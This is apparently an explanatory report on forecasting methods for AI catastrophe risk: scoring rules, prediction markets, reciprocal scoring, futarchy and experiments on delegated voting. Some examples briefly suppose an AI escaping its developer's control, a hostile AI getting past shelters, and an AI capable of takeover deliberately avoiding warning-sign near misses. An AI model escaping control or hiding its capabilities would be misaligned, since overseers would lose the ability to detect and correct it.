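The theorems apply only to questions with two answers, one of them correct. A group estimating a probability would therefore have to vote on something like whether the risk of an AI catastrophe exceeds 1%. Kahng and colleagues say that extending their results to three or more options would require new assumptions about how voters rank the options and which voting rule combines the rankings.

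If the disagreement is about values, competence and gain are undefined. Fairness and the danger of giving one person too much power may still be good reasons to cap weights.

Delegating questions of preference to the well informed can misrepresent voters, as the Aarau simulations show. Li and Pournaras had no correct list of projects to compare against, so they measured accuracy as agreement with the result when everyone casts their own ballot. Agreement was 84.7% when the less engaged half of voters abstained, and 82.5% when that half delegated to the most engaged tenth. The delegates were older and gave few points to a free clothes exchange and a boule project that many of the people they represented wanted. Both projects usually lost their funding. Agreement rose to 90.8% when each delegate cast the average ballot of everyone they represented. To do that, delegates have to find out what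 those people want, however much they know about the subject.

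## Theory: paying for accuracy, and questions that may never be settled

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets reward people for accuracy, which voting does not. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when such rewards make it best for people to report the probability they actually believe. Most of these results assume that the outcome will eventually be known.

### Why honesty gets the best expected score

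The forecaster in the earlier example, who believed 70%, got her best expected Brier score by saying so. The same holds for any belief. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *r*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term depends only on her belief, so no report can change it. The term (*r* − *p*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when she reports exactly what she believes. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if it has this property for every possible belief.

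Some natural scoring rules do not reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome. Someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* then expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, which equals *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*). If *p* is below 50%, this grows with *r*, so a forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6% would do best to report zero.

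A second proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to whatever happened: ln *r* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) if it does not, with higher scores better. It penalizes errors about rare events much more heavily than the Brier score does. Reporting 0.1% when you believe 1% worsens your expected Brier score by as much as reporting 50.9% when you believe 50%, but it worsens your expected logarithmic score about 87 times as much. The drawback is that a forecaster who reports 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so a single careless answer can outweigh years of good ones.

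### When only first place counts

These results assume that each forecaster wants the best possible score, but in most contests she wants a better score than everyone else. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% instead raises that to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

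The incentive can also lead contestants to report small risks as zero. Suppose they forecast twenty unrelated disasters, each with a 3% chance, and one contestant honestly reports 3% for all of them. A rival who reports 0% for all of them wins if none of the disasters happens. The probability of that is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Reporting 0% improves the rival's odds of a prize but makes her forecasts useless to anyone preparing for disasters.

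Some contestants do think this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball games, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then chosen the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The Good Judgment Project, which produced the first superforecasters, gave that title to its top 2%, so its participants also had a reason to care about rank. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that exaggeration can persist in large competitions, but also identifies conditions under which contestants stay close to the truth. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and co-authors in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones.

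Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can make honesty strictly the best choice unless it picks the winner partly by chance. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two contestants, each starts at 50%, and the one with the better Brier score gains half the difference between the scores. If the forecasters in their example report 80% and 90% and the event happens, their scores are 0.04 and 0.01, and the more confident one wins with a probability of only 51.5%. To give skill more weight, the organiser can hold one lottery per question and award the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty remains the best choice in this version only if learning the answer to one question would not change anyone's beliefs about the others. Questions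 about AI often do not meet that condition, because a surprising result on one test of AI ability changes what people expect on the next.

### What a market price averages

In a market, the reward for accuracy is trading profit. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derive the price from what each trader wants to buy. They assume logarithmic utility, which means that a trader values every doubling of her wealth equally. If she has wealth *y* and believes the event has probability *q*, and the price is π, the number of contracts she wants is

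*x* = *y*(*q* − π) / (π(1 − π))

A trader with $1,000 who believes the probability is 12% when the price is 7 cents wants to buy about 768 contracts for $54. She holds back most of her money because she would probably lose whatever she staked. A negative *x* means she wants to sell.

The price settles where purchases equal sales, so the demands add up to zero. Solving for π gives the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If the five experts from the earlier pooling example, with estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%, each brought the same amount of money, the price would be their mean estimate, 12.8%. If the most sceptical expert brought ten times as much as each of the others, the price would be 4.6%. If the most worried expert did so instead, it would be 36.7%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that weighting by wealth may improve accuracy if a history of good judgment has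 made some traders rich. Traders need many settled questions to build that history, and no questions about long-run AI risk have been settled.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) had objected that economists were reading prices as probabilities without a theory to justify it. He considered traders who care only about expected winnings and therefore stake their whole budget on whichever side looks better. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price equals the share of traders whose belief is higher than the price. For the five experts with equal budgets, the price is 20% because one of the five has a belief above 20%, and it would be the same whether that expert said 21% or 99%. A price of π implies only that the mean belief lies between π² and 2π − π², so at a price of 6% the mean could be anywhere from 0.4% to 11.6%.

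Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that traders who stake everything are the extreme case. They calculate that when traders are more cautious and their beliefs span about ten percentage points, the price usually differs from the mean belief by no more than a point. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, also answers Manski by accounting for risk aversion. Their case is convincing for elections but weaker for AI catastrophe, where beliefs are likely to be far apart and prices are likely to be near 0 or 1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that both conditions widen the gap between price and mean belief. Manski himself suggested asking people for their probabilities directly, and paying them by a proper scoring rule if they need an incentive.

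### A market maker that always trades

A trader can profit from what she knows only if somebody takes the other side of the trade, and on an obscure question there may be nobody. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, solves this by turning a scoring rule into a market. Anyone may replace the current probability with her own. When the question resolves, she receives the score for her report and pays the score for the report she replaced, so she gains if she moved the probability towards the outcome and loses if she moved it away. The intermediate payments cancel, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last reports, however many people trade.

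In practice, a program sells contracts at prices that follow from a cost function. For a yes-or-no question on which traders hold *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, Hanson's logarithmic version uses

C(*y*, *n*) = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe C as a record of the total amount traders have paid in. A trader pays the value of C after her trade minus its value before. The current price of a Yes contract is e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)). The sponsor chooses the liquidity parameter *b*, and a larger *b* makes the price harder to move.

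To raise the price from 10% to 30%, a trader must buy enough Yes contracts to raise the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, which takes *b* ln(27/7), or 1.35*b*, contracts. They cost *b* ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25*b*. If *b* is $1,000, she pays $251 for 1,350 contracts. If the event happens, they pay out $1,350, for a profit of $1,099. This profit is *b* ln 3, the difference between the logarithmic scores of 30% and 10%, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) shows for trades of this kind in general.

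Suppose that the push was wrong and a second trader moves the price back to 10% by buying No contracts. Their profits mirror each other:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trader who moves the price from 10% to 30% | +1.10*b* | −0.25*b* |
| Trader who moves it back to 10% | −1.10*b* | +0.25*b* |
| Sponsor, from the two trades together | 0 | 0 |

If the true probability is 10%, the first trader loses 0.116*b* on average, or $116, and the second gains the same amount. Distorting a price therefore creates an expected profit for whoever corrects it, although only experiments can show how reliably people do so. If nobody corrects it, the sponsor gains the first trader's expected loss.

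The first trader puts up 0.25*b*, while the second puts up 1.10*b* for her No contracts. If she is right, she makes 23% on that money, which is an excellent return over a month.

The sponsor subsidises the market and can limit the subsidy in advance. With a starting price of 50%, the most the sponsor can lose is *b* ln 2, or $693 when *b* is $1,000. For other starting prices, *LOPMM* (2026) gives the loss as *b* times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true outcome's final price to its opening price. With the same *b*, a market that opens at 10% can cost the sponsor up to $2,303 if the event happens and up to $105 if it does not. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move but raises the maximum loss proportionally.

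### A contract on human extinction by 2100

No one would be alive to collect on a contract that pays $1 in January 2101 if humans have gone extinct by then, a problem Hanson raises in a blog post, *Refuge Markets*. If humans survive, the contract pays nothing. Buyers can therefore profit only by reselling it at a higher price, so their best guide is what other people will think of the risk, whatever the risk is.

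Selling is hardly more attractive. If the price is 6 cents, a seller who is certain that humanity will survive can buy the opposite contract for 94 cents and receive $1 after 74 years. That is a total return of about 6%, or 0.08% a year. The same 94 cents in bonds paying 4% would grow to about $17. At that rate, a guaranteed dollar in 2101 is worth 5.5 cents today, so selling and waiting for the payout is worthwhile only if the price is at least about 94 cents. Between zero and 94 cents, nobody has a financial reason to hold either side to the end. An error in the price can therefore persist for decades, and the price is very weak evidence of the risk.

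Scoring has the same defect. If a forecaster can receive a Brier score only if the world survives, the extinction term drops out of her expected score, leaving (1 − *p*)*r*². She minimizes this by reporting 0%, whatever she believes.

Real prices show milder versions of the problem. For months, traders on the exchange Polymarket could pay about 96 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that the buyer earned 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, so the price of a bet on his return could be 4% even if nobody believed it would happen. They estimated this discount for locked-up money from Polymarket contracts whose outcome was almost certain. Correcting for it removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency for such contracts to be priced lower the further they were from settlement.

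The distortion pushes low prices up and high prices down. Maresca (2026) explains why in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* A trader who bets on an unlikely event commits a few cents per contract, while one who bets against it commits most of a dollar, so a long wait discourages the second trader more. Maresca cites Lionel Page and Robert Clemen's study of 1,787 markets, which found that prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before resolution but biased towards 50% at long horizons.

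Polymarket and its rival Kalshi now pay interest on some or all open positions. Maresca tested this in simulated markets with AI models as traders. Moving resolution from four days to two years added 0.72 percentage points of bias, much less than Page and Clemen's data suggested, and paying interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy. Interest would also help the seller of an extinction contract, since her 94 cents would earn a return while she waited. But her reward for correcting the price would still be only 6 cents after 74 years, and the exchange would have to stay in business until then. Interest would not help the buyer, because she would be dead if the contract resolved in her favor.

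Extinction risk can distort other long-run prices. Traders who don't care about losing money if everyone dies will value a contract as if survival were certain. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives the example of a contract with a 50% chance of paying a dollar and a one-in-six chance of leaving the buyer no worse off. It is worth 60 cents, because 0.5 divided by 5/6 is 0.6. A high price for a contract on some marvel occurring by 2100 may therefore partly reflect a high risk of extinction.

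Hanson himself suggests trading tickets to a refuge, a shelter where some people could survive a disaster. Tickets are useful before a disaster and should become more expensive as the danger grows. This could work for an asteroid or a pandemic. Ticket prices would be less informative about the risk of an AI takeover, because they also depend on whether traders think a shelter would keep a hostile AI out.

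### Scoring forecasters against one another

If a question won't be settled in time to score forecasts against the outcome, an organiser can score them against other forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with strong track records into separate groups and pay each person for coming close to the median of the other group. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, a forecaster does best by reporting what she expects the median to be. If she thinks the other group is careful and unbiased, that will be the same as her best estimate of the truth.

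That reasoning can break down if people expect laziness. In an example from the paper, three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is stable, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. If everyone knows that one of the three always does careful work, and that such work leads to one answer, only that answer remains stable.

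Karger and colleagues discuss other ways the method can fail. To score well, a forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic should copy its optimism. One who has found an obscure but important article should ignore it, unless the other group is large enough that somebody there has probably found it too. If each of fifty people has a 10% chance of finding it, the probability that they all miss it is 0.5%. Friends in opposite groups could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers should keep membership secret.

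To test reciprocal scoring, the researchers asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities, including oil prices and Covid-19 cases, for the end of that month. One group competed for the best Brier scores. Another, under reciprocal scoring, competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters most closely. A control group could win prizes only by luck. On a standardised measure of error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure that covered each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than the control group.

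This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match a respected panel as to match reality, but weaker evidence that the method would work for questions about extinction. The superforecasters were themselves competing to predict outcomes that would be known within weeks, so the people trying to match them were predicting forecasts tied to the facts. On a question about 2100, each group would be predicting the other's forecasts. A forecaster who privately believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1% would score best by reporting 1%, and the organiser would then see a consensus that may not exist.

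### Settling on a later trader's report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build the comparison into a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and give their own probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the final report takes the place of the outcome for everyone before them. If a trader changes the probability from *s* to *r* and the final report is *f*, her payment is proportional to

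*f* ln(*r*/*s*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*))

This is the average of Hanson's payments for the two possible outcomes, using the final report as the probability. A trader who raises the market's probability from 5% to 15% gains 0.13 if the market ends at 20% and loses 0.05 if it ends back at 5%.

Paying people for agreement normally tempts them to mislead whoever reports next. Here the final trader has seen several reports made after any earlier trader's, and with enough of these later reports, an early false one has almost no effect on the market's final figure. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Traders could also all repeat the opening figure, but they would earn nothing because none of them would have changed it.

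The proof assumes that all traders start from the same prior probability, reason perfectly and hold information that is independent given the truth. None of these assumptions holds in disputes over AI risk. For example, experts rely on many of the same papers. If most traders share a mistake, the final trader probably shares it, and the market will pay people for keeping it. Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step.

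An ordinary market that pays out at its own last price has a worse problem, because nothing outside it determines what a contract is worth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble. The review mentions one that seemed to succeed, in which traders predicted whether scientific experiments would replicate and were right 75% of the time. The organisers paid out at the final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid according to real outcomes, so their success is not evidence of how people trade when they know that none are coming.

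Payment for agreement already settles some real contracts. When traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and the losing side forfeits some of its holdings to the winners. *Mantic Monday* argues that the truth is the natural answer for such voters to converge on. However, they can usually look up what happened, which they couldn't do if asked about the chance of extinction in 2100.

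### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. A respondent scores well if her answer is more common than people predicted, and she earns more points if her own predictions are accurate.

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, and 40% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and those who said no score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Answering honestly raises a person's expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about others'. Someone who privately thinks the risk is high will expect "yes" to be more common than her colleagues predict, so she expects to score better by saying yes.

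Prelec's proof requires many respondents with a common prior. Karger and colleagues cite later work in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. The method is weak for AI risk because it rewards sincerity, and sincere people can all be wrong. A well-organised faction could also raise the score for its answer by predicting that very few people will give that answer, though this would somewhat lower its members' prediction scores.

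### Questions that resolve sooner

A forecaster can also build a track record on questions that will be settled within a few years and concern events that would change the long-run risk. Suppose one such question is whether an AI system will escape its developer's control for a week before 2029. Ann and Ben both give this a 20% chance. Ann thinks the risk of extinction by 2100 is 20% if it happens and 2.5% if it does not, so her overall estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 6%. Ben's figures are 1% and 0.1%, so his overall estimate is 0.28%.

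Ann and Ben will have identical scores in 2029. If an AI has escaped by then, both will be more worried than before, and her estimate will still be twenty times his. The indicator scores only their predictions of whether an AI would escape, not their disagreement about how much an escape matters. Their scores could differ only on an indicator to which they gave different probabilities, and even then we would not know whether the better short-run forecaster has the better long-run view.

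Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that good short-run proxies for existential risk are hard to find. They propose using reciprocal scoring to choose indicators too, with forecasters predicting how informative others will judge each question to be. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* objects that someone who bets on an existential disaster makes money only if it happens, and suggests bets on near misses instead, which would pay out while people are alive to collect. These bets are a useful guide only if disasters usually come with near misses, and an AI capable of taking over might have good reason to avoid a near miss.

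### Markets that are conditional on a policy

Someone deciding what to do about AI needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. In 2000 Hanson proposed a system called futarchy. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* describes it as using markets to evaluate whether policies deliver what they promise. One market would trade contracts that pay out if a disaster happens, with all bets cancelled unless the government adopts the policy. A second market would trade the same contracts, with all bets cancelled if the government adopts the policy. The government would then choose the option with the lower contract price.

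The trouble is that the two prices describe the worlds in which each choice gets made, and those worlds may differ in other ways. Suppose that an AI treaty would halve the risk of a disaster in all circumstances, but governments are much more likely to sign one after alarming incidents:

| | Alarming incidents (30% chance) | No such incidents (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign | 80% | 10% |
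| Risk of disaster without a treaty | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster with a treaty | 10% | 1% |

Governments sign the treaty in 31% of cases, mostly after alarming incidents, so the risk among those cases is (0.24 × 10% + 0.07 × 1%) / 0.31, or 8.0%. Among the cases with no treaty, it is 3.6%. Perfectly informed traders would set these prices, and a government that followed them would reject the treaty even though it cuts the risk from 7.4% to 3.7%. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about mask mandates, which governments tend to impose when many people are already dying.

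Srinivasan and colleagues note that decision markets need some randomness in the choice, so that every option has a real chance of being taken. If a lottery decides whether to sign a treaty, and only bets on decisions made that way count, the prices show the treaty's effect. But few governments would decide on an AI treaty by lottery, and anyone who bet correctly on extinction still could not collect.

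Karger and colleagues instead ask for the probability of an outcome as things stand, and again assuming that the government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. The difference is an estimate of the policy's effect. Using this approach, they had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters rank American policies against Covid-19. At least one of the two scenarios in each comparison never happens, so the researchers had to score each team by how well it predicted the other team's forecasts.

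## Experiments on delegating votes to better-informed people

Whether delegated voting makes a group more accurate depends on how many people delegate and whom they choose. In studies with volunteers, Berinsky and colleagues concluded that people delegate much as the team's random models assume, and those models are favorable to delegation. But Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, found that people delegate far too many votes, and that letting poorly informed members abstain seems to work better than delegation.

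### A theorem in favor of some delegation

Mooers and colleagues model a group choosing between two answers. All members want the correct one, and everyone knows which members are experts. The experts all have the same known competence, *p*. Each non-expert knows her own competence, which lies between 50% and *p*, but not that of the other non-experts. She can either vote or delegate her vote to an expert picked at random.

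The theorem holds for any number of experts, at least two non-experts and any continuous distribution of competence between those limits. Under these conditions, there is always an equilibrium in which some members delegate and the group is strictly more accurate than under direct voting. In an equilibrium, no member can gain by changing only their own choice.

The proof uses Andrew McLennan's 1998 result that when everyone wants the same outcome, the best pattern of behavior must be an equilibrium. If someone could gain by departing from it, the whole group's result would improve too, so it wouldn't be the best. Direct voting is not an equilibrium here, since a member who is right only half the time would do better to delegate. The best pattern must therefore include some delegation.

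In a group of five with one expert, only the least competent members should delegate their votes to the expert. Suppose the expert is right 70% of the time and the other members 60% on average. One member's choice matters only if the other four votes split evenly. If nobody else has delegated, the expert is right in 61% of such ties, so a member who is right 50% or 55% of the time should delegate. If one person has already delegated, the expert holds two votes, and a tie arises only when both remaining voters disagree with the expert. The expert is right in only 51% of those ties, so a member who is right 55% of the time should vote. Members can't see what the others have done, so they must allow for both cases. If competence is spread evenly between 50% and 70%, only members below 54.3% should delegate.

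The guarantee also depends on some members doing little better than guessing. In a group with an odd number of members and a single expert who is right 70% of the time, the guarantee fails if all the others are right more than 60.4% of the time. The log-odds formula then gives the expert less than twice the weight of the weakest member, so even one delegation would give the expert too much weight.

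### Why abstention has no such guarantee

Mooers and colleagues compare delegation with majority voting in which members may abstain, which they call "direct democracy". The proof for delegation also works for abstention when the number of voters is even, but not when it is odd. With an odd number, if everyone else votes, a member who is right half the time affects the result only when the others are tied. Her vote is then as likely to be right as the coin toss that would break the tie if she abstained, so she gains nothing by abstaining. Everyone voting is therefore an equilibrium, and it may be the best one.

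Groups can also get stuck in an equilibrium with too much abstention. Suppose one of three voters is an expert who is right 70% of the time, and the other two are usually almost as good, averaging 65%. With direct voting, the group is right 74.1% of the time. In the only symmetric equilibrium with abstention, both non-experts always abstain, so the group is right 70% of the time. Neither non-expert gains by voting while the other abstains, because a vote against the expert only creates a tie, which is decided by a coin toss.

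Neither delegation nor abstention is always better. In the examples that Mooers and colleagues calculated, abstention usually did better in larger groups when competence was spread evenly. Most of the gains over direct voting were only about 1% to 3%.

### The box experiment

To test whether people find the good equilibrium, Mooers and colleagues recruited 300 participants, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box. Each participant received a message that named one of the colors and gave the probability that the message was accurate. That probability was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Each group had either five members, including one expert, or fifteen members, including three experts, and the experts changed from round to round.

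Non-experts could vote or delegate in some sessions and vote or abstain in others. Experts had to vote. Because experts could not pass on the votes delegated to them, the procedure was closer to proxy voting than to full liquid democracy, but unlike in proxy voting, non-experts could not choose which expert received their vote.

For these groups, the theory predicts rare delegation, more frequent abstention and small gains from both:

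| Prediction for the best equilibrium | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct voting | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Non-experts who delegate | 21.5% | 16.2% |
| Accuracy with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Non-experts who abstain | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |

Participants abstained about as often as predicted but delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as predicted. They delegated less when their messages were more reliable, but even among those whose messages were at least 65% reliable, 37% delegated in groups of five and 27% in groups of fifteen. The corresponding abstention rates were 9% and 13%.

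Over-delegation is most harmful when it leaves one person deciding alone. In a group of five, two delegations give the expert three votes, and the group is then right 70% of the time, which is worse than direct voting. The expert gets this majority in about a fifth of decisions if each non-expert delegates with the predicted probability of 21.5%, and in 69% of them if each delegates half the time.

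Mooers and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, they simulated how people who delegated or abstained would have voted, and in the other, they asked those people directly. Across the two versions and two group sizes, delegation was less accurate than direct voting in three of the four cases. Abstention was equally or slightly more accurate in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant.

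That is unsurprising for an experiment of this size. Each version produced 240 decisions by groups of five under each rule. If a rule is right in 72% of 240 decisions, the margin of error is almost six percentage points either way, and every predicted gain is under two points. Delegation also gave the same answer as direct voting in more than 70% of decisions, and abstention did so in more than 84%, so only the remaining decisions could show any difference between the rules.

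### What resampling adds

Mooers and colleagues simulated each treatment 100,000 times to learn more from the decisions where a rule and direct voting gave different answers. For each simulation, they drew at random from the real participants, allowing repeats and keeping each person's choices together. They then formed new groups and generated as many decisions as in the real experiment, 240 for groups of five and 120 for groups of fifteen. They compared each rule with direct voting on those decisions where the two differed.

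Averaged over the two versions, direct voting did better than delegation in 70% of the repeats for groups of five and 67% for groups of fifteen. It did better than abstention in only 44% of the repeats for groups of five and 31% for groups of fifteen.

These figures are shares of simulated experiments, and the differences in accuracy are much smaller. For groups of five, the most common result was that direct voting was right in 54% of the decisions where the two rules disagreed, and delegation in 46%. The rules disagreed in about a quarter of all decisions, so this is a difference of about two percentage points in overall accuracy.

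Resampling adds no information beyond what the 300 participants provided. If about 30% of the repeats favor delegation, the data are quite compatible with delegation being the better rule. The two versions also disagree for groups of five, with 85% of repeats favoring direct voting in one and only 55% in the other. The box experiment is therefore strong evidence that people delegate too much, but weak evidence that groups do worse as a result. *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, stated without qualification that delegation underperformed both alternatives. The revision says more cautiously that the possible improvements did not appear.

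### The moving-dots experiment

A participant who reads that her message is 55% reliable and the expert's is 70% reliable may delegate just because the second number is larger. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran another experiment without giving participants such numbers. They recruited 550 people through Amazon's online labor market, Mechanical Turk, and showed each of them 300 dots for one second. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and participants had to say which way the coordinated dots were going. These made up 5% of the dots for participants in groups of five and fifteen, and 3%, or nine dots, for those in groups of 125.

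After a long training stage, each participant did 120 of these tasks, giving their own answer to each before the group voted. The experts, who were the 20% of each group with the best record over the latest 40 tasks, had to vote. The other participants could vote or delegate in some groups, and vote or abstain in others. Participants were not told after each task whether they had been right.

The experts were only slightly more accurate than everyone else. They were right 63% of the time on the easier (5%) tasks, against 58% for non-experts, and 59% of the time on the harder (3%) tasks, against 55.5%. Participants estimated their own accuracy to within a percentage point on average, but they overestimated the experts' accuracy, putting it at 71% on the easier tasks and 70% on the harder ones. Mooers and colleagues attribute this error to participants overlooking luck, since people picked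 for a good recent run usually do less well afterwards.

This mistake affects how much weight an expert seems to deserve. By the log-odds formula, someone who is right 71% of the time deserves 2.8 times the weight of someone who is right 58% of the time. At the experts' real accuracy of 63%, the ratio is only 1.6, so an expert with even one delegated vote in addition to their own has too much weight.

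Delegation was again more common than abstention, more than twice as common in groups of five and 60% more common in groups of fifteen. Participants' actual accuracy barely predicted whether they would delegate, but their beliefs about their own accuracy and the experts' predicted it well. The gap between delegation and abstention was just as large among people with similar beliefs, so those beliefs did not explain it.

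All the methods became more accurate as groups grew, from about 65% for groups of five to between 90% and 95% for groups of 125. Direct voting did best overall, followed closely by abstention. In the resampled data, direct voting beat delegation in 87% of repeats for groups of five, 97% for fifteen and 95% for 125. It beat abstention in 58%, 69% and 48%. This is better evidence against delegation than the box experiment, because the smaller groups made many more decisions (1,440 for groups of five and 720 for groups of fifteen). The result for groups of 125 is less reliable because it comes from a single group under each rule.

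### Why people delegate more than they abstain

One possible reason is that abstaining feels like shirking and delegating does not. If so, people would abstain too little, but in the box experiment they abstained about as often as they should. Another is that participants distrusted the other non-experts and delegated to help the experts outvote them. If so, people who learned that many others had just delegated would have delegated less in the next round, but Mooers and colleagues found very little sign of this.

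They favor the explanation that people compare themselves with the expert and forget about everyone else. If a decision involved only one voter and one expert, delegating would always be sensible. The harm comes from many people delegating at once, and the question "Do you want to delegate?" doesn't remind people of the others. Someone thinking of abstaining is more likely to ask who will be left to vote. The high rate of delegation among people with very reliable messages fits this explanation, though neither experiment tested it directly.

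Delegating by mistake also does more harm than abstaining by mistake. Both remove a useful vote, but delegating also gives an extra vote to somebody who may already have too many. Mooers and colleagues calculate that, in groups of fifteen, the largest possible loss from delegating badly is more than six times the largest possible gain from delegating well.

### Delegating to people one knows

In both experiments, the experts were labeled as such. Berinsky and colleagues instead let participants decide for themselves whom to trust. In 2022 they ran six experiments with 168 participants, in groups of 14 to 50, in places such as classrooms and company workshops where people already knew one another. They collected more than 11,000 votes and report 62 delegation graphs, which map who delegated to whom.

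Each task had eight yes-or-no questions on one topic, such as the location of famous landmarks or the results of upcoming soccer matches. Participants saw a description of the topic and then either answered the questions themselves or named someone in the group to answer for them. That person could delegate too. At the end, everyone answered the questions they had delegated. The researchers could therefore compare delegation with direct voting for the same people on the same questions, and estimate the competence of all participants, including those who had delegated.

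Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases (46%), with rates ranging from 22% to 80% depending on the topic. According to the fitted curve, someone with an estimated competence of 43%, the average for the weakest of four bands, would delegate about 61% of the time. Someone at 88%, the average for the strongest band, would delegate about 36% of the time. Stronger participants tended to delegate less and attract more votes. Both tendencies were statistically significant but weak, with correlations of 0.17 in absolute value, so many votes must have gone to people who were no better than average.

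The votes mostly stayed spread out. Of those who voted directly, 15% received one delegation, 6% received two and about 5% received five or more. Five groups did four tasks each and the sixth did twelve, for a total of 32 combinations of group and task. Berinsky and colleagues found no evidence of concentrated power in 31 of them. In one experiment, however, more than half of the votes went to a single participant. The number of people who together controlled half the votes was roughly the square root of the size of the group, or about seven in a group of 50.

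The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation was more likely overall to find the truth, but they give no figure for the gain in their main text and put the comparison in an online appendix. Mooers and colleagues point out that the share of correct answers was not significantly higher with delegation than with direct voting, and that there were few data points. With 32 combinations and eight questions each, there are only 256 group answers to compare. If these were all independent, the margin of error for a group that is right three-quarters of the time would be about five percentage points. The actual margin is larger because one set of delegations decided all eight answers in a task, so the true gain could easily be zero.

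### Why the two teams reach different verdicts

Neither the box experiment nor the experiments among acquaintances found a significant difference in accuracy between delegated and direct voting. The teams reached different conclusions partly because they measured success differently. Berinsky and colleagues tested whether people meet the conditions of their theorem for large groups, which are that delegation raises average competence and that no one collects too many votes. Mooers and colleagues tested whether delegation in small groups improves on direct voting and on abstention, which the other team did not test. People can meet the conditions for success in very large groups and still delegate too much in a group of five.

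How participants found their experts matters too. When a fifth of the group is labelled expert and only they can receive votes, heavy delegation inevitably concentrates power. If half the non-experts in a group of fifteen delegate, the three experts hold nine of the fifteen votes. The acquaintances also delegated far more often (46% of the time) than theory recommends for the box experiment, but they could choose anyone, and their votes spread across more people.

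The experiments among acquaintances also used questions better suited to delegation. Competence varied much more, with band averages from 43% to 88%, while everyone in the box experiment was between 50% and 70%. By the log-odds formula, a person who is right 88% of the time should get nearly five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, whereas an expert in the box experiment should get only about twice the weight of an average non-expert. Some of the acquaintances were probably wrong more often than right on a given topic, and a group gains when such people delegate to almost anyone.

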